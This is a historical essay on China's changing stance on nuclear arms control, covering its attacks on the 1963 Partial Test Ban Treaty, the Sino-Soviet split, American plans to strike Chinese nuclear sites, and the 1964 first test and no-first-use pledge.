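# China and nuclear arms control: from denouncing the 1963 test ban to joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992

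## The three treaties, and China's position before 1963

On 31 July 1963 the government of the People's Republic of China denounced the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had just negotiated, as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world". *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965), an early study in *The China Quarterly*, quotes the phrase from the official *Peking Review*. China has never joined that treaty. In March 1992 it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, after more than two decades outside it. In September 1996 it signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, but it has still not ratified it. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs publishes a list of arms control agreements that marks the NPT as "acceded" and the CTBT as "signed",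 and omits the 1963 treaty.

The change is puzzling because Beijing's complaints of the 1960s still applied in the 1990s. The NPT it joined in 1992 was as unequal as when it refused to join in 1968, with one set of rules for states that had nuclear weapons and another for states that did not. China's situation, or its leaders' view of it, must have changed.

### What the treaties ban, and whom they bind

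The Partial Test Ban Treaty, also called the Limited Test Ban Treaty, bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. It permits underground tests if no radioactive debris spreads beyond the testing state's borders. Underground tests were left out of the ban because the negotiators could not agree on verification. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space*, the talks lasted eight years and stalled over whether anyone could tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake without sending inspectors. Moscow would allow no more than three inspections a year on its territory, and Washington would accept no fewer than seven. In July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union set the underground question aside and finished the treaty within ten days. It took effect that October. Any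 state may join at any time, but each of the three original parties can veto amendments.

Neither France nor the People's Republic signed. The "China Republic of" listed as a party in the UK Parliament's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* is the rival government on Taiwan, which joined in August 1963.

The NPT, which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970, covers the possession of nuclear weapons but not testing. The treaty text, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) as *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines "nuclear-weapon states" as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. They promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anybody or help other states make them. The remaining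 parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to verify their compliance. Every party also undertakes to negotiate in good faith towards ending the arms race and towards disarmament, though the article sets no deadline or numerical targets. A party may leave on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

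The Arms Control Association's *Timeline of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT)* lists 190 parties to the treaty, with only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan outside it. For China, membership mainly restricts what it may export and whom it may help. It must insist on IAEA safeguards when it sells nuclear material to states without nuclear weapons. The treaty does not limit how many warheads China may build, stop it from testing them, or require it to open its own facilities to inspectors.

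The CTBT is simpler in principle and applies the same rule to everyone. Each party undertakes not to set off any nuclear explosion, including underground, whether to test a weapon or for any other purpose (treaty text in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must all ratify it first. By August 2026 it had 179 parties, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026), but nine of the 44 had not ratified it or no longer did. China, the United States, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed without ratifying, Russia revoked its ratification in 2023, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed. *Nuclear Testing* (Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, 2026) describes a network of more than 300 monitoring stations that is already operating and detected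 all six North Korean tests. On-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect.

How far a treaty binds China depends on whether China has signed, ratified or acceded to it. The IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms* gives the usual meanings of these terms. A state that signs a treaty requiring ratification shows that it is willing to continue towards membership. It has not yet consented to be bound, but it must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the later act of consent that makes the terms binding. Accession has the same legal effect as ratification, but it is open to a state that never signed, which can then join in a single step a treaty that others have already negotiated.

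China acceded to the NPT and is a full party to it. Under the CTBT it has only the looser duty of a signatory. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (July 2026 edition) lists China's signature on 24 September 1996 but no ratification. In place of a binding ban, China has a testing moratorium, which its government declared as policy and can end the same way. The moratorium reached its thirtieth anniversary in July 2026, and *Holding the line* (2026), a commentary in the state-run newspaper China Daily, marked the occasion by praising Chinese restraint. The United States alleges that China broke the moratorium with a concealed test in 2020, which Beijing denies.

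### Security, status and recognition

Most explanations of China's change of course appeal to security, status or recognition, which are easily confused. Security here means protection from attack and from coercion by the threat of attack. Status is a state's rank in the eyes of other states. Recognition is formal or practical acceptance as a legitimate member of a group, for example through an embassy, a UN seat or a place in a negotiation.

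Chinese leaders gave both security and status as reasons for wanting the bomb. On the day of China's first test, in October 1964, the Chinese Government (1964) spoke of American "nuclear blackmail" and said the United States had forced China to arm. A year earlier Chen Yi, the foreign minister, had told Japanese journalists that nuclear weapons were "a mark of a first-class power" and that China needed to test them for its prestige. The remark is quoted in Sinha (1964), *Brief Analysis of the propagandist statements on disarmament and nuclear-free zone*, a confidential paper by an official in India's foreign ministry. India had lost a border war to China little more than a year before, and Sinha was looking for evidence of bad faith, so the selection of quotations calls for some caution. But Chen Yi also cited the needs of defence in the same interview, and both motives may have been real.

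China had nuclear weapons for seven years before it had a seat at the United Nations, so the bomb did not by itself bring recognition. Signing a treaty raises the question of recognition more directly, because the other signatories may not accept that the government signing is a government. Diplomats plainly thought it worth guarding against the risk that a shared treaty would imply recognition. In August 1963, as states were signing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, Britain put on record its view that a signature by an unrecognised regime would not bring about recognition by anybody else. South Korea, Cameroon and Dahomey (now Benin) attached declarations to much the same effect. The UK government's *UK Depositary Status List* reproduces them all.

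### A government outside the United Nations

The Communists won the Chinese civil war in 1949, but the Nationalist government withdrew to Taiwan and kept China's seat at the United Nations until October 1971. Few Western states recognised the Communist government in the 1950s, and the United States did so only in 1979. Beijing was partly responsible for this isolation. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, recalls in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that the Communist Party soon cut off most relations with Western governments and scientists.

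As a result, China was almost entirely absent from nuclear diplomacy. The UN conferences on peaceful nuclear energy in 1955 and 1958 brought thousands of scientists to Geneva, but, as Hecker notes, none came from the People's Republic. China was also absent from the test-ban talks, which started in 1955 in a UN subcommittee made up of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada. When experts met in 1958 to design a system of controls, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Romania took part, but China did not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then negotiated among themselves for more than three years. The test ban they had reached by the summer of 1963 followed eight years of talks in which China had taken no part.

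### Nuclear threats and the decision to build a bomb

In the same years the United States repeatedly threatened China with nuclear weapons. Chinese troops entered the Korean War against American forces in the autumn of 1950, and that November President Truman told reporters that use of the atomic bomb was under active consideration. The Eisenhower administration hinted again during the armistice talks in 1953 that it might use nuclear weapons, though historians disagree about how clearly the hints reached Beijing.

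The next nuclear threats against China came over Taiwan. In the autumn of 1954 Chinese artillery began shelling small islands off the mainland coast that the Nationalists still held. Eisenhower prepared to attack China with nuclear weapons in defence of the government on Taiwan, and in March 1955 he said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on military targets, much as one would use a bullet. He made such preparations again when China shelled the islands in 1958. China had no nuclear weapons of its own and had to rely on its alliance with the Soviet Union. It is doubtful that the threats achieved much. Chinese and Soviet records suggest that they were not needed to prevent a wider war and did not persuade China's leaders to give up their objectives.

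They may well have hastened the Chinese bomb. Mao Zedong and the party leadership decided to build one in January 1955, in the middle of the first Taiwan Strait crisis. That timing is the best evidence from these years for a security motive. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had visited Beijing only a few months before, and the Soviet Union was now offering help with nuclear energy. The dates alone therefore cannot show whether the crisis or the Soviet help weighed more in the decision.

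China already had some nuclear expertise and material. Qian Sanqiang, the physicist whom some call the father of the Chinese bomb, had returned in 1948 after more than a decade in France with Frédéric and Irène Joliot-Curie. According to the Nuclear Museum, an American history project, Irène Joliot-Curie gave a Chinese colleague ten grams of radium in 1951 to support the country's research. But a weapons programme needed uranium, reactors and trained staff on a scale that only an industrial ally could supply.

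### The Soviet promise of 1957 and its withdrawal

Khrushchev had mixed feelings about giving China nuclear help, because a Chinese bomb would weaken Moscow's military lead within its own bloc. Drawing on Chinese and Russian archives, Shen and Xia argue in *Between aid and restriction* that he agreed to help with nuclear energy in 1954 only because he needed Mao's backing in the power struggle after Stalin's death. The help was substantial, and the two governments signed six accords between 1955 and 1958. According to an essay from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, these covered uranium mining, the training of Chinese students in the Soviet Union, a research reactor and a cyclotron, among other things.

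The most important agreement for weapons came on 15 October 1957. By Beijing's later account, the Soviet Union agreed to provide a sample atomic bomb and the technical data for making one. China in turn publicly supported Soviet positions on disarmament, according to another Wilson Center essay, while it pressed ahead with its own programme.

On 20 June 1959 Moscow went back on the promise. The Chinese government complained four years later that the Soviets "unilaterally tore up" the agreement and refused to hand over either the sample or the data. Shen and Xia trace the reversal to the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, which made Soviet leaders fear that an ally willing to shell islands under American nuclear protection might drag them into a war. Sinha, writing without access to the archives, gave other reasons: the Soviet Union was talking to the United States about stopping the spread of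 nuclear weapons, the Soviet arsenal already protected China, and a bomb programme would burden China's poor economy. These reasons are consistent with the archival account, and the talks with Washington were the one Beijing remembered. If the talks did contribute to the reversal, the Soviet Union had begun to treat a Chinese bomb as something to bargain away.

By August 1960 Moscow had recalled all its specialists from the weapons programme. Shen and Xia nevertheless credit Soviet aid with laying the programme's foundation. Hecker argues that the break helped, because China would probably not have succeeded as it did if it had kept relying on Soviet expertise. That is speculation, but it is compatible with Shen and Xia's judgement, since China kept the training and equipment it had already received and had to work out the bomb itself.

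Throughout this period China kept calling for disarmament. Sinha records that in May 1958 Chen Yi spoke to West German correspondents in favour of suspending nuclear tests. According to the study in *The China Quarterly*, he told German correspondents that same month that China would make atomic bombs. In April 1959 Zhou Enlai, the premier, proposed a zone free of atomic weapons across East Asia and the Pacific, just after condemning the arrival of American nuclear weapons in South Korea. By August 1960 China had extended the proposed zone to include the United States. Sinha read these appeals as a tactic to keep American missiles out of Japan and South Korea until China could deter an attack itself. They could also have been sincere, since a country without nuclear weapons, facing one that had threatened to use them, had every reason to want them gone. But none of the proposals included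 a promise that China would not build its own, and Beijing gave the nuclear-free zone little publicity at home.

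## 1963: why China attacked the Partial Test Ban Treaty

China's leaders opposed a test ban at least two years before the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. In 1961 Luo Ruiqing, chief of staff of the Chinese armed forces, said that China would not let a ban "cheat" it out of a nuclear arsenal, according to a declassified CIA bulletin from that October published in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014). By the summer of 1963 China was little more than a year from its first nuclear test, which it would conduct on a tower above ground. The treaty prohibited its parties from conducting such tests. This is enough to explain why China did not join, but not why its government spent months attacking a treaty it could have ignored.

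China began attacking the treaty before negotiators concluded it on 25 July. *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* cites a Chinese editorial of 19 July headed "U.S. Nuclear Fraud Exposed". The Chinese government then issued formal statements on 31 July, 15 August and 1 September. The second and third answered statements from Moscow, which replied to all three. When the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) appeared in late September, each government had published three statements.

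### What the Chinese government objected to

Beijing's simplest complaint was that the treaty banned too little. The United States and China had no diplomatic relations, but their ambassadors to Poland met occasionally in Warsaw. On 7 August, two days after the signing, the Chinese ambassador, Wang Bingnan, made this complaint to his American counterpart, John Cabot. According to Cabot's report, the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in Poland to the Department of State* (1963), Wang said the treaty made it legal for the United States to keep making nuclear weapons, testing them underground and using them, while it restricted countries that needed a defence against those weapons. He called the treaty a fraud that made nuclear war more likely.

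Nobody disputed that the treaty left out underground tests. The British and American negotiators would have preferred a full ban, but on 15 July, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note* on the talks, Khrushchev withdrew even the two or three inspections he had offered earlier. Iraq, one of the first countries to sign, complained at the United Nations that underground tests could continue.

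Iraq still thought the treaty worth having, whereas Beijing considered it worse than nothing. The Soviet government replied that the treaty gave the United States no freedom it had lacked before. The Soviets were right on that narrow point, because the treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and underground testing was already legal.

China's stronger argument was that the treaty restricted countries unequally. The three original parties had years of testing behind them, large stockpiles and the means to continue testing underground. A country that had never tested would, by signing, give up the easiest way to find out whether its first bomb worked. The treaty would therefore preserve the gap between the two groups, and the countries with the bomb would keep their power to threaten the others. Two days before the government's first statement, the New China News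 Agency, the official news service, wrote that the treaty "cannot restrict the United States, whereas it can restrict others". By "others" the agency meant above all the socialist countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The New Zealand newspaper Press carried the comment in *'Nuclear Blackmail'* (1963).

China's complaint that the treaty demanded unequal sacrifices is hard to fault, but its claim that the treaty created a nuclear monopoly goes too far. The treaty made it harder and more expensive for a newcomer to get the bomb, but a determined government could still do it. The ban applied only to states that joined, and even they could test underground. India, which signed in 1963, carried out its first nuclear explosion underground in 1974.

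Wang also objected to how the treaty had been negotiated. He asked how a few nuclear powers could decide questions that affected all humanity, and said that no major international question could be settled without China. He was particularly angry about Kennedy's television address of 26 July, in which the president had warned of nuclear weapons in the hands of countries "stable and unstable, responsible and irresponsible". To Wang, this was the tone of a "world overlord". Because his complaint was about China's status, a stricter treaty drawn up by the same three governments would not have resolved it.

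China made another charge against Moscow alone. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson 2000) describes how Soviet officials responded favourably, from August 1962, to American proposals for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons. The Chinese government protested in a series of memoranda, telling the Soviets that they must not "act for China in assuming the obligations to refrain from manufacturing nuclear weapons" (quoted in Sinha). The complaint had no legal bearing on the test ban, since the Soviet Union signed only for itself. But Beijing had reason to suspect that the Soviets would trade away its interests again after they broke their promise of 1957, a grievance that the Chinese government made public on 15 August.

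China's last objection concerned Taiwan. Taiwan's Nationalist government joined the treaty on 23 August, and a week later the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, argued that China would have fallen into a "two Chinas" trap if it had signed. This cannot have been the original reason for refusing, because Beijing had denounced the treaty more than three weeks before Taiwan joined. It was still a real obstacle, since sharing membership with the Nationalists would have weakened Beijing's claim to be the only government of China.

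### The proposal for a world summit

In its statement of 31 July the Chinese government also offered an alternative. Every country, nuclear or not, would declare that it would not use, export, import, make, test or stockpile nuclear weapons. All would destroy the weapons they had, together with the means of delivering them, and disband their weapons laboratories and factories. Zhou Enlai sent the proposal to other heads of government on 2 August, and Peking Review (1963) printed his letter. He asked for a conference of the leaders of all the world's countries to discuss complete prohibition and four measures to start with:

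- dismantle all military bases on foreign soil and withdraw all nuclear weapons from abroad;
- create nuclear-free zones in Central Europe, Africa, Latin America and the Asian and Pacific region, the last to include the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Japan;
- stop exporting or importing nuclear weapons and the technical data for making them;
- end all nuclear tests, including those underground.

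Unlike China's earlier calls for a nuclear-free zone, this plan would have barred China itself from building a bomb, at least on paper. The burden would still have fallen unevenly, because China had no nuclear weapons to destroy and the United States had by far the most to lose from closing foreign bases. The proposal included no inspections, and Cabot told Wang in Warsaw that general disarmament was impossible without verification.

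Wang had brought a shorter draft for the two governments to issue jointly. They would propose the Asian and Pacific zone, and the United States would withdraw its bases and nuclear weapons from the areas around China. China would undertake nothing beyond joining in the proposal. Yet Wang seemed to want an answer. Cabot had expected to meet again on 2 October, but Wang pressed for an earlier date and they agreed on 11 September.

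Only weeks before, in a letter to the Soviet party on 14 June that Sinha quotes at length, the Chinese Communist Party had argued that communists should propose general disarmament in order to "expose and combat" the imperialists' preparations for war. The party thought popular pressure might even force the imperialists into some kind of agreement, but it said anyone who presented disarmament as the main road to peace was deceiving the people. Sinha concluded that the summit plan was meant to justify a Chinese bomb once other governments had turned it down. China did later use the plan this way. On the day of the first test, the Chinese Government's *The Atomic Bomb* (1964) argued that China would not have needed to develop nuclear weapons if others had accepted complete prohibition.

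### Moscow's answer

On 20 August the Soviet government replied that China was not ready to produce nuclear weapons in any quantity. N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* quoted its central claim that making "two or three bombs" would solve nothing for China and would exhaust its economy. The Soviets added that China did not need the bombs because the might of the Soviet Union and its allies guaranteed Chinese security, and that only this protection allowed China's leaders the "luxury" of attacking the treaty. They also accused those leaders of not caring how many capitalist states got nuclear weapons, so long as China could get one and "see what it's like".

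The economic argument was reasonable but incomplete. China was poor, and a few bombs would not have made it the equal of the United States. According to an American intelligence memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Khrushchev made a related point that summer, saying that exploding a device was not the same as producing weapons, as Britain and France had learned. But a government that wanted to deter an attack, or to be taken seriously, might find two or three bombs well worth the money.

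The Soviet promise of protection was less convincing, because China was most likely to need protection in a war over Taiwan, the kind of war Soviet leaders had been anxious to avoid in 1959. The Chinese government had already rejected the idea of Soviet protection on 15 August. It called Moscow's claim that the socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear weapons for their survival "chauvinistic".

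China and the Soviet Union had been quarrelling for years by then. Khrushchev believed that communist and capitalist states could live in peace and that nuclear war would be a catastrophe for both. Mao's party accused him of giving up the revolution to please Washington. In July 1963 a delegation led by Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow for talks on these differences, and bitterly broke them off as the test-ban negotiators were arriving. Burr and Richelson think the test-ban negotiations may have been the reason. To the Chinese, it looked as if Khrushchev had chosen the Americans over them.

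The treaty then turned an argument about doctrine into a conflict between two governments. The CIA's *Bloc Survey* (1963) describes Beijing accusing the Soviet leaders of betraying their own people, and Moscow calling the accusation "impudent". By mid-August, the CIA's *Bi-Weekly Propaganda Guidance* (1963) described the fight as almost entirely between nations rather than Communist parties. While the two parties were only arguing about Marxism, Beijing could expect Soviet help in a war, but it could hardly count on help from a government it publicly accused of treachery.

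### What Chinese leaders told Pakistan in private

Zhou Enlai and Chen Yi, the foreign minister, discussed the treaty with Pakistan's ambassador, Raza, on 12 August 1963. A Chinese transcript, *Record of Conversation between Premier Zhou Enlai, Vice Premier Chen Yi* (1963), is in the Wilson Center Digital Archive. Much of what they said matched China's public position. Chen called the treaty a fraud and said that accepting underground tests would establish a "nuclear and political monopoly", above all an American and Soviet one. He told Raza that China could not sign because the treaty was "targeted against us". The monopoly argument was therefore more than propaganda for foreign audiences, though Chen was also trying to win Raza over.

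Chen's other great worry was that the United States might give nuclear weapons to India. Sinha, an Indian official who would surely have noticed this argument, did not include it when he listed the main public arguments a few months later. Chen may have stressed it because Pakistan was India's rival. The worry had some basis, though. In September 1961 George McGhee, the State Department's chief planner, had proposed encouraging India, and perhaps helping it, to test a bomb before China did. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, vetoed even a cautious approach to the Indians, arguing that it would start the United States down "a jungle path".

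Chen's fear of an Indian bomb is hard to reconcile with what Chinese officials said elsewhere. The CIA bulletin that quoted Luo Ruiqing also reported a Chinese foreign minister, presumably Chen himself, as saying that war would become less likely if more countries had nuclear weapons. In Warsaw, five days before the meeting with Raza, Wang had told Cabot that the peoples of the world wanted to prevent nuclear war, not the spread of nuclear weapons. Beijing opposed non-proliferation rules that would restrict China, but it already wanted to keep India from getting the bomb.

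Zhou was also more relaxed in private about relying on the Soviet Union. He told Raza that if the United States attacked China, the alliance treaty with Moscow would come into effect, and that this was for the Soviet people to decide, not Khrushchev as an individual. Three days later his government publicly rejected the claim that socialist countries depended on Soviet nuclear weapons. Zhou may have been trying to reassure a worried friend, or he may have believed that the alliance still had some deterrent value but that China needed its own bomb in case the alliance failed.

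Zhou spent much of the conversation on Khrushchev's weakness. He said Kennedy had understood that Khrushchev offered his right cheek when someone struck the left, and that Washington was holding out the prospect of better relations with China only to frighten Khrushchev into more concessions. As an example, Zhou cited the long Warsaw meeting of 7 August, which he described as an American probe of China's attitude. He did not mention that Wang had brought a draft joint statement to that meeting and asked for another meeting soon.

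When Raza wondered whether the Americans might sincerely want better relations, Chen Yi said they could prove it by giving back Taiwan, restoring China's rights in the United Nations, ending the economic blockade and removing the bases that threatened China. None of these demands concerned the wording of a test ban, which suggests that a better treaty alone would not have persuaded China to join without a change in its relations with the United States.

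### What Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted from the treaty

Chen's claim that the treaty was aimed at China came close to describing Kennedy's motives. Kennedy told the National Security Council on 22 January 1963 that his main purpose in the negotiations was "to halt or delay" the development of a Chinese bomb. He expected China to be the chief American adversary from the late 1960s onwards, and thought that a treaty without China would not mean very much. The next day Averell Harriman, the diplomat who would lead the American team in Moscow, wrote to him suggesting that once the United States and the Soviet Union had reached agreement, they could together compel China to stop developing a bomb, "threatening to take out the facilities if necessary".

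In February the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, how to make China accept a test ban. They replied in April with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to sabotage, a blockade, a South Korean invasion of North Korea and the use of a tactical nuclear weapon on a Chinese target. They also considered inducements such as trade and membership in international organisations, some of which Chen Yi would later ask for. But General Curtis LeMay, who signed the covering memorandum, thought overt force unrealistic without Soviet cooperation. He also pointed out that China might sign under pressure and then break its word. This undermined the whole idea, because nobody had a way to hold China to a treaty it joined only because of threats.

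Kennedy repeatedly considered seeking Soviet help with China. In May his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised China with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, but Dobrynin instead complained about the American plan for a NATO missile force that would include West Germany. Kennedy considered giving up the plan to win Soviet help, but Rusk objected that the allies were too deeply involved. On 21 June, a White House meeting about the test-ban talks touched on an "accidental drop" on Chinese nuclear facilities. Glenn Seaborg, head of the Atomic Energy Commission, noted this in his diary, as Unredacted's *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities* (2014) describes, but the State Department deleted the passage from its published history.

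Harriman arrived in Moscow on 14 July. Kennedy instructed him to tell Khrushchev that even a small Chinese nuclear force "could be very dangerous to us all", and to find out whether Khrushchev would act to limit or prevent Chinese nuclear development, or accept American action to do so. The British agreed that Harriman should raise this sensitive subject with Khrushchev alone, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Embassy in the United Kingdom*. Historians disagree about what Kennedy meant by "action". Burr and Richelson think it could have included military force, while others think he had no specific plan. Bundy later dismissed it all as "talk, not serious planning or real intent". The record of the preceding months makes that hard to accept, although officials who explored an attack were not necessarily close to ordering one.

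Khrushchev was not interested. He could not agree to isolate China while France also refused to sign, and he played down both the Sino-Soviet quarrel and the Chinese bomb. He told Harriman that having the bomb would make China more restrained, because those without nuclear weapons "shouted the loudest". He could hardly have discussed an attack on another communist state in any case, and some of his colleagues were already unhappy about the break with Beijing.

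On 18 July, in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, Harriman reported a theory, which he was still testing, that Khrushchev wanted as many countries as possible to sign the treaty so that China would be isolated in opposing a cause popular in the developing world. Yuri Zhukov, foreign editor of the Soviet party newspaper *Pravda*, had told him that if "all 130 countries" joined, the pressure on China would be extremely great, particularly from Africa. Harriman called the idea too nebulous to guide his tactics, but it explains Khrushchev's interest in the treaty better than any plan to stop the Chinese bomb by force.

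The Chinese had guessed much of this. On 22 July, with Harriman still in Moscow, the New China News Agency accused Washington of exploiting the Sino-Soviet split to get Soviet help in keeping China from becoming a nuclear power, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *China Claims Split Is Helping U.S*. The accusation was fairly close to Harriman's actual instructions. In August the State Department dismissed a similar charge of collusion as propaganda, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*. There was no collusion, but only because the Soviets had refused. Chen Yi judged this correctly when he told Raza that the two powers might wish to unite against China but would not find it easy.

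The treaty did none of what Kennedy had hoped for. It did not mention China, bind states that had not joined it or provide a way to punish them. China could still lawfully build and test a bomb, and it did. American officials next put their hopes in a non-proliferation agreement. In late 1963 Rusk said American interest in one was "95%" due to China.

### What the refusal cost

More than a hundred states signed the test ban within months. France, Albania, North Korea and Cuba were among the few that stayed out with China. Khrushchev had therefore largely succeeded in isolating China, and many of the signatories were newly independent countries whose friendship Beijing was trying to win.

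China could gather little support against the treaty. Even Pakistan, which shared China's hostility to India, would not stay out for Beijing's sake, and few other countries in Asia or Africa were likely to. Chen Yi asked Raza that Pakistan not sign, or at least sign with conditions. Raza answered that staying out would cause legal and technical difficulties, and that his government would sign while calling for a ban on underground tests and the eventual destruction of all nuclear weapons. Pakistan had also agreed to sign in Moscow on behalf of the Philippines, which had no relations with the Soviet Union. Chen thanked Raza and called the Pakistani position "rather good".

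The evidence that China lost anything lasting is weaker. American officials spoke of worldwide indignation, but they had an obvious interest in saying so. State Department analysts had predicted in May that China would present itself as a peaceful friend of Asian and African independence to limit the diplomatic damage from a nuclear test, and the proposal for a world summit fits that prediction. According to one CIA report, Zhou was also open about the bomb with a friendly African leader, telling Modibo Keïta during a visit to Mali that China would test a nuclear device in October 1964. China cared what Asian and African countries thought, but in 1963 their disapproval was not enough to make it give up a weapon it considered essential.

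### American plans to attack China's nuclear sites

Kennedy's officials began planning without the Soviets almost as soon as Khrushchev turned Harriman down. On 31 July, the day of the first Chinese statement, the Pentagon asked the Joint Chiefs for a plan to attack the Chinese programme with conventional bombs. The plan they finished in December required so many sorties that they suggested studying a nuclear attack on the same sites. Burr and Richelson believe civilian officials ignored the suggestion.

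In September 1963 Chiang Ching-kuo, son of the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek, came to Washington and proposed sending commandos from Taiwan to attack China's nuclear sites. Kennedy asked him whether anyone could really fly 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, a nuclear site in northern China, without losing the aircraft. He did not want another Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba, which he said had been based more on hope than on a realistic view of conditions. The CIA and the Nationalists nevertheless agreed to set up a group to study such raids.

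Even if commandos had destroyed everything at Baotou, they would not have stopped China's first nuclear test. American intelligence believed that a reactor there was producing plutonium for the bomb, but China was using enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou. American analysts thought the Lanzhou plant was unfinished, but it was producing suitable material by mid-January 1964.

Robert Johnson, a planner at the State Department, made the case against attacking China's nuclear sites. In a long study in 1963, he had argued that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power in Asia. He expected China to remain far weaker than the United States and to want the weapon mainly to deter an attack on its own territory. In April 1964, he considered the use of force in *An Exploration of the Possible Bases for Action* (Johnson, 1964). He estimated that a successful strike would put the known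 sites out of operation for four or five years at most. The United States could not be sure it had found them all, and after rebuilding them China would be better prepared for a second attack. Johnson concluded that the threat did not justify high military risks or serious political damage. He thought covert action was more feasible politically, but doubted that it would work.

Johnson also considered whether arms control could provide a justification for an attack. He thought this most unlikely and expected no Soviet help, but he wrote that negotiations could "further isolate the Chinese" and so help prepare the way for action on other grounds. He was a planner writing after the test ban had taken effect, and his paper recommended caution. Even so, his remark is close to Beijing's 1963 allegation that Washington saw arms control partly as a means of putting pressure on China.

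Bundy was still drawn to the idea of a strike, and complained that a summary of Johnson's views played down the political effects of a Chinese bomb. But by the late summer of 1964, satellite photographs showed a test site nearly ready at Lop Nur in western China, and Lyndon Johnson, president since Kennedy's assassination, was running for election. The president met Rusk, Bundy, the defence secretary Robert McNamara and the CIA director John McCone on 15 September. They decided against an unprovoked American attack, though the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered '64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* calls the decision tentative. They left open joint action with the Soviet Union, according to the summary of Bundy's memorandum in Burr and Richelson (2001), *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964*. At lunch that day Rusk had shown little interest in finding out exactly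 when the test would come, and McCone (1964), in *Memorandum for the Record*, wrote that Rusk already regarded it as inevitable. Bundy met Dobrynin again at the end of the month, but the Soviets would not join in. On 29 September the State Department told the press that a Chinese test might be near, hoping that the world would be less impressed if it knew in advance.

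## 1964 to 1971: the first test and the rejection of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

China exploded its first atomic bomb at three in the afternoon of 16 October 1964, two days after Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. The bomb stood on a steel tower about 100 metres high at Lop Nur, in the desert of Xinjiang. Conventional explosives compressed a core of highly enriched uranium until it could sustain a chain reaction, a design known as implosion. The blast was equal to roughly 22,000 tons of TNT, somewhat more than the Hiroshima bomb. American scientists had expected a plutonium core, but they learned from the fallout that it was uranium.

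China had not joined the Partial Test Ban Treaty, so the test broke no promise. Its leaders published their justification the same day.

### The statement of 16 October 1964

The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964) puts self-defence first. The government wrote that China could not "remain idle" while the American nuclear threat grew, and was therefore "forced" to test. It cited American nuclear submarines based in Japan, Polaris missile submarines in the Taiwan Strait and elsewhere, and the "multilateral nuclear force", the planned NATO missile fleet that Dobrynin had complained about in 1963. The claim about the Taiwan Strait appears to have been premature, because the US Navy began Polaris patrols in the Pacific only in December 1964.

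The Chinese government also repeated its 1963 charge that the test ban was a fraud that protected a nuclear monopoly. As evidence, it could now cite the several dozen underground tests that the United States had carried out in the year since signing and used to improve its weapons.

Mao had long called the atom bomb a "paper tiger", and the government repeated in its statement that people, not weapons, decide wars. It therefore had to explain why China would spend so much on a bomb. It said China wanted to break the nuclear powers' monopoly so that everyone would give the weapons up. "They have it and you don't, and so they are very haughty," it said of the Americans and their partners. Once the opponents of those powers had the bomb too, it argued, nuclear threats would work less well and complete prohibition would become more likely. Events have not supported this theory. Four more states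 have since built nuclear weapons and kept them, and the first five still have theirs.

The most lasting part of the statement was China's one-sentence promise never to be the first to use nuclear weapons "at any time and under any ...". The pledge did not depend on other states making the same promise, and it made no exception for an invasion or a losing war. It also covered states without nuclear weapons, since they could never use such weapons first.

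China gave up little in 1964 by promising not to use nuclear weapons first. It had tested one device and had no missile to carry a warhead, and a first strike on either the United States or the Soviet Union would have been suicidal. The United States would have given up a great deal by making the same promise, because NATO planned to use nuclear weapons if Soviet tanks were overrunning Western Europe. Inspectors also had no way to check whether a government meant to keep such a promise. China's pledge could still have been sincere, because a country that wanted the bomb to deter attack had no use for striking first, and the pledge was a way to tell nervous neighbours so.

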